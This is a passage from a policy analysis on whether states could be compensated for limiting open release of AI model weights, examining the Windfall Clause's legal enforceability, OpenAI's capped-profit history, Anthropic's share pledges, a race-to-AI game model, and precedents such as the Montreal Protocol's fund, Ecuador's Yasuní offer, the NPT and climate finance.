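Foreign states could also tax the closed models their residents use, without waiting for a share of an American dividend. France introduced a 3% tax on some digital services in 2019, and the United States responded by threatening tariffs. At that rate, France would need $117 billion of taxable AI sales a year, equal to more than 3% of its GDP, to collect $3.5 billion. AI sales in France are far below that, but they would probably grow if the strongest free models disappeared. The United States could offer not to retaliate against such taxes in return for limits on open release. This would require no money from Congress, but a later president could withdraw the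 offer.

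## Test whether a company would keep its pledge

A state paid from an American dividend would depend on later members of Congress, while a state paid from a company's pledge would depend on later directors and shareholders, who might regret the promise once it cost them money. *The Windfall Clause* considers many of the ways a pledge could fail. The closest thing to a real test is OpenAI, which capped its investors' profits in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025.

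### Whether directors may promise the money

Directors of a Delaware company must act in its interests, and a shareholder could argue that giving away hundreds of billions of dollars breaches that duty. Delaware judges usually defer to directors under the business judgment rule, which protects decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest, even if the results are bad. For gifts, judges are guided by a 10% tax limit, which has rarely been tested. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on this point, the two sides disputed whether a company's gift to a museum was worth 7% of its net income or between 15% and 17%. The judge approved the settlement without deciding which figure was right. *The Windfall Clause* found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

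Under the illustrative payment schedule, a signatory would owe less than 10% of its profit until that profit reached about 1.9% of gross world product, or $2.3 trillion at today's output. A larger payment should survive a legal challenge if courts judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They argue that directors would avoid risks worth taking if judges looked back at every decision that turned out to be expensive. The drafters compare the Clause to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, the company granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that were worth over $5.3 billion when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for running a start-up, but in 2005 nobody knew that Facebook would succeed.

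This defence gets weaker as a windfall gets closer, since the expected cost rises. If a pledge were likely enough to pay out to interest a finance ministry, it would also be easier for shareholders to attack. A company could protect itself by asking its shareholders first, and Anthropic made its gift of shares subject to their approval. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). OpenAI's commercial arm now has the same legal form, so both companies probably have more freedom to give than the ordinary corporations that O'Keefe and colleagues analysed.

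Chinese directors might face fewer objections to a large donation because China's Company Law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", although nobody can enforce that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues caution that none of them is an expert in Chinese law.

### Whether a court would enforce the promise

American courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift. The distributor could make the pledge an ordinary contract by promising something in return, such as setting up grant programmes and publicising the company's generosity.

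A court could also enforce the promise under a doctrine called promissory estoppel if somebody had relied on it. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, gives the example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The university has continued its fund-raising campaign in reliance on the promise, so the donor's estate owes the rest. Under the *Restatement*, a charitable pledge is binding even without proof of reliance. California and New York still require some reliance, but setting up a distributor for the money would probably be enough.

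If a state stopped its developers from releasing models openly because of a pledge, that heavy reliance should help persuade a judge that the pledge was binding. But judges may limit the remedy "as justice requires", so the state might recover only its losses and not the much larger sum the company had promised.

If a shareholder asked a Delaware judge to stop the windfall payments, the judge would weigh the shareholder's loss against the harm to others. Judges rarely take contract rights away from an innocent party. In 2012 shareholders of El Paso, an energy company, challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan, and the judge thought they would probably prove their claim. He still refused to let El Paso look for a better buyer, which would have imposed terms that Kinder Morgan had never accepted.

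The shareholder would probably also be too late. Delaware judges generally allow three years for such claims, counting from the day the company made the contract. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract that the company signed in 1986, and the judge rejected the argument that each new payment was a new wrong. If a company signed a Windfall Clause in 2027, shareholders would have until about 2030 to challenge it, probably long before any large payment was due.

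### Who could sue

Only the distributor would have a contract with the company, so a foreign government waiting for its share would have little legal recourse if the company failed to pay. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right. A government that merely hoped for a grant from the distributor would not qualify. *The Windfall Clause* does not discuss whether foreign states could sue.

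The government could not easily make the distributor act either. If the distributor were an American charity, usually only a state attorney general could sue its managers for misusing the money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposes that a charity's charter name an outside "contract plaintiff" with the right to monitor and sue the managers. A government that had given up open release could ask for this role, but it could then sue only the distributor and would still need the distributor to sue the company.

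A direct contract between the state and the company would be better. It would set out the payments and the release limit, and send disputes to arbitration in a neutral country. Courts in the more than 170 countries that have joined the New York Convention enforce foreign arbitration awards, so the state could pursue the company's assets in most places where the company does business.

Winning in court might not be enough against a company with windfall profits, which would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten judges, or overwhelm its opponents. They suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor could also receive access to any AI system that would give the company an advantage in litigation.

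### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory could move its profits to a subsidiary or a sister company that had not signed. To prevent this, the drafters propose binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. Multinationals avoid some taxes by leaving profits abroad, but this would not work against a contract that covered foreign profits from the start.

The company could also pay its profits to shareholders as dividends before the distributor receives anything. Delaware law allows dividends only from a company's surplus, which is what remains after its debts, and a binding pledge would count as a debt once it was due. If the pledge were only a public statement, the company could legally pay out those profits first.

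The drafters show that selling the AI business to a company that had not signed would usually fail as a way to avoid the Clause. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion and the Clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders with $1 trillion. If the company sold the business for $2 trillion, the price would count as profit and the Clause would take two-thirds of it, leaving shareholders with only $667 billion. They would gain only if a buyer paid more than $3 trillion, and then the distributor would gain too.

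An early sale would be harder to prevent. A company could sell a promising project before anyone knew what it would earn, for $100 billion, which is too little on its own to trigger a payment. Researchers can also leave and take their knowledge with them. In 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, and licensed its technology without buying the company. A contract could cover spin-offs and later owners of the technology, but it could not stop employees from resigning.

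A foreign state should also check what would happen to the pledge if a government taxed the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suitable tax could replace the pledged payment, so that companies don't pay twice. They would accept a well-designed global tax but not a poorly designed national one, and an independent body would judge whether a tax qualifies. If that body accepted an American tax, money that foreign states were expecting would go to the US Treasury.

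### A model in which firms want to join

Some economists would expect a company to keep its pledge if that served its interests. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, explores when that would be the case. The paper adds a pledge to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms race to build transformative AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

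Each firm has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", meaning how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

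Now suppose every firm pledges to give away a share of the prize. If donation enmity, the gap between the firm's values and the funded causes, is 0.4, a dollar given away is worth 60 cents to the firm. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so rivals put less pressure on the leader, who can afford to be safer. The paper's equations give these results for the same lead:

| | No pledge | Half the prize pledged | 71% pledged |
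|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Rival's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Both firms do better by promising most of the prize to others, because without the pledge they would probably have no prize at all. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases. In their main example, two firms that do not yet know who is ahead benefit from pledging the whole prize as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4.

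Firms also have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. If five firms compete instead of two and nothing else changes, the limit on donation enmity in the same equations rises from about 0.42 to 0.67. The firms would then join even if they disliked the funded causes more than a rival's victory.

The paper's third finding is that firms rarely want to withdraw after they learn one another's capabilities. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a leader whose lead is at least *e* would be fully safe anyway, so it gains nothing from the pledge and would rather keep the money. With the main example's settings, the leader is this far ahead in 56% of races between two firms and 24% of races among five. A company with a large lead is also the most likely to owe a windfall payment.

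A more serious problem is that the pledge helps the leader during the race, by calming its rivals, but the money is due after the race. In the last column of the table, the winner's payoff is 0.71 if it pays and 1 if it defaults. Bova and colleagues assume that it pays. They recognise that a winner might be strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but argue that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves.

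Several other simplifications matter to a state. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, which in 2026 would include Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. The model has a single winner, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. All the players are firms, so the model leaves out governments deciding whether to allow open release and recipients who could retaliate if the money failed to arrive. Bova and colleagues suggest that future work add several winners, repeated negotiations, and competitors other than firms. The model gives companies a reason to sign, but it doesn't show why a state that stops its developers from releasing models openly should expect payment afterwards.

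### What happened to OpenAI's cap

In 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, created a "capped-profit" company to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, according to *Breaking Down Anthropic's Ownership* in the newsletter Market Memo. OpenAI helped fund the research behind the Windfall Clause, whose drafters cited the cap as a precedent.

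The cap lasted six years. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the most advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025. It also says the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no upper limit on their returns.

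The cap was part of the investors' legal agreements with OpenAI, so it was stronger than a company policy. It ended because everyone who could have blocked the change accepted it. The non-profit was due to receive the excess profits, but it also controlled the company that wanted to remove the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the restructuring and let it proceed with conditions. The people around the world who were supposed to benefit from the excess had no formal say, and neither did their governments.

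The Foundation received about a quarter of the company in return. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the stake at roughly $130 billion soon after the restructuring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. They are probably worth more now, because investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). New share sales have reduced the Foundation's portion, but between a fifth and a quarter of the company would be worth $250 billion to $310 billion.

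Whether the public lost by the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as a simplification, that investors had put in $10 billion, all with returns capped at 100 times their investment, or $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $800 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap, but a quarter share would bring it $200 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, against $1.25 trillion from a quarter share. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at a total payout of about $1.33 trillion. The restructuring gave the Foundation a valuable asset immediately, but it lost most of the money it would have received from an extreme windfall.

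### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation has promised much more than it has spent. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but Newsday notes that it gave no time frame. In March 2026 its board chair wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, with part of that going towards the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years.

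In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. Over the past eight months, the same article reports, it has approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. The 2025 grants were 0.025% of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets, and the $1 billion is about 0.6%. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The comparison is a little harsh, since the Foundation received its stake only in October 2025 and can't easily sell shares in a company that is not yet public.

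The money has also gone mainly to recipients in the United States. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly all of the 2025 total, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations across the country. The foundation added $9.5 million in a second round and committed another $50 million for 2026. In May 2026 it set aside $250 million to study the effects of AI on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). These may be good uses of the money, but a foreign government could not have claimed any of it, even though OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity".

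### Who has signed

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause in the six years since the 2020 report. Companies that expect a windfall are less likely to sign, so a signature would be some evidence that the company did not expect to pay.

The companies have chosen to give shares instead. Anthropic's public benefit fund is the largest such gift that a company has made directly. Its founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees give away. Together with the fund, these commitments would dedicate about 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. But the founders' pledges are personal promises, and Anthropic's directors could not enforce them for a foreign state.

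### A policy, a contract, or shares in trust

Pledges differ in who can cancel them and who can object.

| Form of the pledge | Who can cancel it | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The directors, at any time | Usually nobody |
| Contract with a distributor | The company and the distributor together | The distributor |
| Contract with the state | The company and the state together | The state |
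| Shares in a fund the company owns | The company, unless the fund's terms prevent it | Depends on the fund's terms |
| Shares in an independent trust | Nobody, if the trust is irrevocable | The trustees against the company; the beneficiaries against the trustees |

Anthropic's fund belongs in the fourth row. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. That flexibility makes the fund less useful to a state, because Anthropic still owns the recipient of its gift. Anthropic has not published the fund's detailed governance rules and, according to Business Today, has not said whether the fund's stake has a ceiling.

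Anthropic already has a more independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. These shares let the trustees choose some of the company's directors, but they were not designed to pay anyone. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. A trust built to pay states for giving up open release would instead need a claim on the company's profits, no votes, and terms that stockholders could not change without the trustees' consent.

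OpenAI's history suggests why shares are safer than a promise about future profits. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is property, which the company cannot take back by changing its policy. Shareholders can sue directors who move valuable assets to another company at an unfair price, so trustees who held shares could sue over the kind of early sale that could defeat a Windfall Clause. The trustees would need protection against new shares that ranked ahead of theirs. If the company sold new shares of the same rank at a fair price, the trust's percentage would fall, but the value of its stake would not.

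Ownership does not guarantee payment, though. The OpenAI Foundation has a fortune but can largely decide when to spend it and on whom. The founding document of a trust for states would have to remove that freedom by setting out the payments. Delaware law allows this, since people can shape a trustee's duties by specifying the purpose of the relationship, according to a 2023 opinion published by the Delaware Courts. The document could name the states, require the trustees to distribute a fixed number of shares after each year without a prohibited model release, and let the states sue if the trustees refused.

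The main obstacle would be the cost to the company. One per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $10 billion today, about nine times the expected cost of the Windfall Clause on the corrected estimate. Directors could not defend the gift by saying they would probably never have to pay it, so they would need shareholder approval, a public benefit purpose or a good commercial reason. Ten states sharing the $10 billion equally over ten years would each receive $100 million a year, if the share price did not change. That is too little to outweigh China's interest in publishing models, but a small state could estimate its value more confidently than that of a share of a windfall in 2060. The state would still depend on the company's home government to let the trust operate, and governments have also broken promises to pay.

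## Compare with earlier payments to governments for restraint

Directors and shareholders can undo a company's pledge, but governments also have a record of paying other states, or promising to. Since 1991 rich countries have paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave oil in the ground in exchange for foreign money. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance.

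| Scheme | What states gave up | Promised or asked | Paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, since 1990 | Ozone-depleting chemicals, later some greenhouse gases | $965 million for 2024–2026, $695 million for 2027–2029 | More than $4 billion since 1991 | Members ended 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances |
| Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT offer, 2007–2013 | 846 million barrels of oil | $3.6 billion | $10 million to $15 million | Ecuador opened the fields to drilling |
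| NPT, since 1970 | Nuclear weapons | No sum in the treaty; €96 million for the voluntary fund in 2024 | €91 million in 2024 | Most states abstained, four acquired weapons |
| Climate finance goal, 2009–2025 | Nothing specific | $100 billion a year by 2020 | About $83 billion in 2020, $136.7 billion in 2024 | Payers met the goal two years late |

### Paying factories to give up ozone-destroying chemicals

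The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Factories used them mostly in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and developing countries were reluctant to give up a cheap technology that rich countries had used for decades. Members agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

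The Fund pays the incremental cost of compliance, which is the extra expense to a country of switching chemicals. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $1.5 million on new equipment and $400,000 on a more expensive coolant, but saves $200,000 on energy, its incremental cost is $1.7 million. If foreigners own a quarter of the factory, the Fund excludes their share and pays $1.275 million. The experts who estimate the Fund's future needs deduct 15% from the cost of converting factories to allow for foreign ownership, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

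Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Vietnam, which joined in 1994, has stopped using three of the main groups of these substances, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Since 2016 the Protocol has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier coolants. HFCs don't harm ozone, but they strongly warm the climate.

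Donors have mostly paid what they agreed to pay, but they don't always agree to pay what experts think is necessary. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is left over from earlier periods. The previous total was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, so the agreed sum covers 41% to 57% of it. Many delegates objected that the sum was too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

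The United States, one of the donors, replied that the last replenishment was too high and that the Fund's committee would probably approve little more than half of it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The money left over equals about a third of that replenishment, which partly supports this argument.

Members had other reasons to comply. They may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. In 2025 members suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in one group of refrigerants. Substitutes were also available. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, which runs many of the Fund's projects, says that firms start investing their own money once they know the alternatives. In Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development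 Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, it describes Brazilian companies converting whole product lines beyond what the Fund paid for. UNIDO has an interest in saying this, but its account fits the small size of the payments. The $695 million comes to less than $5 million for each of the roughly 145 developing countries in the Protocol.

Payments for withholding model weights would have to continue for longer than the Fund's payments for converting factories. An owner who has converted a factory has little reason to switch back, so the Fund's costs should fall. The technical panel expects needs of only $600 million to $700 million for 2033 to 2035. A developer that withholds one model will have a stronger one to publish within months, so the payments would have to be renewed every year.

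The incremental cost of non-release would also be hard to calculate. Moonshot or Mistral could document the customers it lost, but open models earn little revenue, and much of what Beijing or Paris would lose is influence abroad, which company accounts don't record. A fund that followed the ozone formula would compensate the firms fairly cheaply but leave most of the governments' loss uncompensated. The ozone payers also made deeper cuts earlier than the countries they paid, whereas the payers in a non-release deal would let their own closed laboratories go on selling the strongest models.

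### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Ecuador's proposal is closer in form to a payment for non-release, because a government offered to leave a valuable asset unused if others compensated it. President Rafael Correa announced the plan in 2007. It covered three oil fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon rainforest, with reserves of 846 million barrels according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Ecuador set up a trust fund for the compensation on 3 August 2010.

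According to The Hindu, Correa asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years. That is a little over $4 for each of the 846 million barrels. PBS (2013) described the request as half the market price of the crude, but the crude would be worth $42 billion even at $50 a barrel. The Convention on Biological Diversity's description, half of the revenue the state would lose, makes more sense. A later estimate, in the Convention's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*, puts the lost revenue above $10 billion, which would make the request about a third of the loss.

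Three counts of the money raised differ widely on pledges but much less on cash received. UNDP recorded $52.2 million committed and $10.2 million deposited, according to figures obtained by Climate Home News. Amazon Watch, a campaign group, counted $116 million in pledges and $13 million in donations. The scheme's commissioner claimed to have raised about $300 million, according to Ecuador Times, but only $13 million had reached the UN trust and $2 million a national one. The higher totals probably include debt relief and aid for other projects.

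By the most generous count, Ecuador received about 0.4% of what it asked for. At Correa's price, the $13 million would have paid for about 3 million barrels, less than an hour of world oil demand in 2013. Ecuador had spent $7.3 million on the fund-raising campaign. Correa ended the scheme on 15 August 2013, saying he had asked the world for shared responsibility, not charity.

Donors had grounds for caution. Ecuador had defaulted on foreign bonds in 2008, and Correa's government kept a parallel plan for drilling. It did offer donors certificates that they could redeem if a later government extracted the oil, but their value depended on Ecuador's ability to repay. The debate in *Ecuador’s Yasuní-ITT Initiative*, which Martin opens, examines why Germany, the largest European donor, withdrew its support. Dirk Niebel, then its development minister, feared setting a precedent for other countries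 to demand money for leaving resources alone. Paying states to give up open release of model weights would raise the same fear.

Ecuador began pumping oil from the fields in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59% of voters chose to stop, without any foreign payment. Voters can evidently want restraint for its own sake, although nobody has yet held a comparable vote on publishing AI models.

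States that withhold AI models would need to be paid sooner than Ecuador did for leaving Yasuní's oil underground, because a model becomes outdated within a year or so, while oil keeps its value. When the money failed to arrive, Ecuador could still sell every barrel. A state that waited six years for payment could still publish its old models, but few people would want them. Donors could also value part of Yasuní's oil separately, since each barrel left underground prevented some emissions. A limit on open weights doesn't bring partial benefits in this way if only some states keep it.

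### Peaceful nuclear technology in return for no weapons

The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. In return, its members commit to a wide exchange of peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiations on disarmament. Much of the practical help comes through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. Its Technical Cooperation Fund supports projects in health, farming and nuclear training.

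Members pay into this fund voluntarily, but the agency sets a yearly target and gives each member a share of it. In 2024 members pledged €92.2 million and paid €91.2 million, which was 95% of the €96 million target, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Over the ten years to 2024 they paid about €828 million of the €869 million asked of them. In the worst year they paid 92.4% of the target.

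Individual payments were more uneven. Of 177 members in 2024, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Most of those 50 are poor countries with tiny shares, so the fund lost little from their nonpayment. Spain paid none of its €1.97 million share, which made up about two-fifths of the shortfall. The United States and China, the two largest contributors, each paid 98.6% of their shares. Members raised the target to €98 million for 2025, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024).

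This good record is weak evidence that money can buy restraint. The IAEA reports that its programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024. Even with donations outside the fund, resources averaged about €900,000 each, which would not persuade a government to give up a weapon it wanted. Most states had no weapons programme to abandon, and many valued the assurance that their neighbours would abstain too. States also don't have to join the NPT to be eligible for the money. Pakistan never signed the treaty and built nuclear weapons, yet it belongs to the IAEA and can apply for projects.

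Payment in technology has a risk that cash avoids, which is that the recipient can use the technology for the activity the payer wants to prevent. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A payer that offered computing clusters in exchange for non-release could face a similar problem, since a state can use the same chips to train the next model it wants to publish.

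The NPT comparison fails for relying states in particular. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still own and run a power station, so it keeps the useful part of the technology. A relying state that lost new open models could do much of the same work with a closed model, but only on someone else's servers. Its claim to payment would resemble that of a country allowed to buy electricity but not to build a reactor.

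### The $100 billion climate goal

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate. The promise came with a general expectation that recipients would limit and report their emissions, but no country had to give up anything specific to receive money, and no donor had to provide a set share.

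Climate finance reached about $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021, a combined $27 billion or so short of the goal of $100 billion a year. It passed the goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion, and rose to $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count. Data for 2025, the last year of the goal, will not be available until 2027.

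The 2024 climate finance total included $30.5 billion of private investment. Public finance was $101.6 billion, down 2.6% from the year before, according to eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* objects that the growth came from private investors and development banks, not governments' own aid. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion, about 7% of the total and less than in 2022.

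Climate finance for adaptation, such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops, has done worse. The Adaptation Fund, which gives only grants, collected pledges of $50.2 million at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. That was a sixth of its $300 million yearly target, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing. Spain pledged more than half. Lee's *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million* (2026) reported on 17 November that the Fund expected to add any later pledges to its tally, but ten days later ETV Bharat's *COP31* (2026) reported that India was still discussing a total of $50 million.

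In 2021, donors pledged $232 million to the Adaptation Fund, including $50 million from the United States, according to FBC News' *$232 million pledged for Climate Adaptation Fund* (2021). In 2025 the total was about $135 million, according to Down To Earth's *Global Adaptation Fund Board got less than half of minimally required funding*. Germany's pledge fell from about $70 million in 2025 to $11.1 million in 2026. The Fund can accept money at any time, but most of its pledges come at the annual UN climate conferences. Its goal is to raise at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, and countries have projects worth nearly $2.4 billion waiting for funding, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026). Four years of pledges at the 2026 level would bring in $200 million.

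Negotiators can also change a promise before it falls due. In 2021 rich countries undertook to double adaptation finance to about $40 billion by 2025. Four years later, a draft dropped the fixed sum and called for efforts to triple the 2025 level, according to Down To Earth's *COP30*. Tripling $40 billion would give $120 billion, but if the 2025 level proves to be $30 billion, the target would be only $90 billion. Developing countries wanted the $120 billion in the COP31 text and did not get it. The COP31 text would have left the baseline open until November 2027, and governments failed to adopt even that, according to Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*. A state selling restraint would do well to insist on a fixed sum in a named currency.

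Climate finance eventually reached its target with help from private investors, who funded solar farms because they could earn money selling electricity. Private investors would not make up a shortfall in government payments to a non-release fund, because withholding a model earns them no return. But a non-release deal could have few payers, and they would know exactly what they were buying. A single payer that missed an instalment to China could not blame others, as rich countries could when climate money fell short.

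### Why some promises held

The ozone fund had four advantages. Donors had agreed how much each would contribute, the extra cost could be measured, factories had substitutes for the chemicals being phased out, and countries outside the treaty lost trade. The other schemes had only some of these advantages. The table below compares each scheme, and a possible payment for not openly releasing AI models, on all four.

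| | Ozone fund | Yasuní | IAEA fund | Climate goal | Non-release payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set share for each payer | Yes | No | Yes, but members may refuse | No | Nobody has proposed one |
| Measurable extra cost | Yes, project by project | Roughly, from the oil price | No | For some projects | For the firm, hardly for the state |
| Substitute for what states give up | Yes | None | Nuclear power and medicine | Increasingly | Closed models, for some uses |
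| Trade penalty for outsiders | Yes | No | Partly, through export controls | No | Possible, through chips |

Because the ozone fund had all four, its success does not show which one mattered most. The best evidence on shares comes from comparing the IAEA's fund with the Adaptation Fund. Both depend on voluntary money and have modest annual targets, about €100 million for the IAEA's fund and $300 million for the Adaptation Fund. Members paid 95% of the IAEA's target in 2024, while the Adaptation Fund's 2026 pledges came to 17% of its target. An IAEA member knows its share to three decimal places, and a public table shows which governments have not paid. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* describes Canada's C$3.93 million as a "voluntary assessed contribution" that fulfils the country's financial obligations.

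The comparison makes the IAEA look somewhat better than it should, because its members set their own target and keep it low enough to pay, while the Adaptation Fund asks for what it thinks it needs. Like the IAEA's members, ozone donors chose a lower sum, agreeing to about half of the technical panel's estimate. A state that hears of a 95% payment rate should also ask how the payers chose the sum.

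Fixed contribution shares would be awkward for a payment that stops open release. The IAEA's shares follow the UN's scale, which mainly reflects the size of each economy. If the same shares applied to a payment of $1 billion a year, the three states the money is meant to pay would owe much of it themselves, with the United States owing $250 million, China $147 million and France $42 million. Exempting all three would remove almost 44% of the contributions, which the other states would have to make up. Japan's bill would rise from $77 million to $138 million and Germany's from $59 million to $105 million. Both would probably ask why they should pay the United States, a richer country, to restrain its own companies.

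Payers could reproduce trade penalties more easily than the ozone agreement's other advantages, since the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips. Such penalties would work less well against China, and import bans do little to stop people from downloading a model. The ozone rules could be enforced at the border because refrigerants and refrigerators are physical goods. Governments still disagree about how much HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, factories release, and atmospheric measurements indicate higher emissions than countries report. Published models are much easier to detect than these emissions.

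### Shrinking aid budgets

Governments made the ozone and climate promises when aid was stable or growing. Aid from rich countries fell by about 7% in real terms in 2024, and forecasts made in 2025 had it falling another 9% to 17% that year. The United Kingdom plans to cut its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) points out that the climate figures for 2023 and 2024 mostly predate the steepest cuts.

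Governments tend to cut voluntary payments first. According to the IAEA, its voluntary monetary contributions fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, in 2024, while its assessed contributions, which members owe as a condition of membership, rose by 2%. One year is weak evidence, and some members also pay assessed dues late, but a government that needs savings can skip a voluntary payment without breaking any rule.

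Donors have often preferred voluntary funding. From the 1980s, some large contributors pressed UN bodies to accept budgets that grew no faster than inflation, and later budgets frozen in cash terms, which inflation reduced each year. The IAEA's work was growing at the same time, so the agency came to rely more on voluntary money, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. If governments funded payments for non-release through an existing UN body, they would probably face the same pressure to keep the money voluntary.

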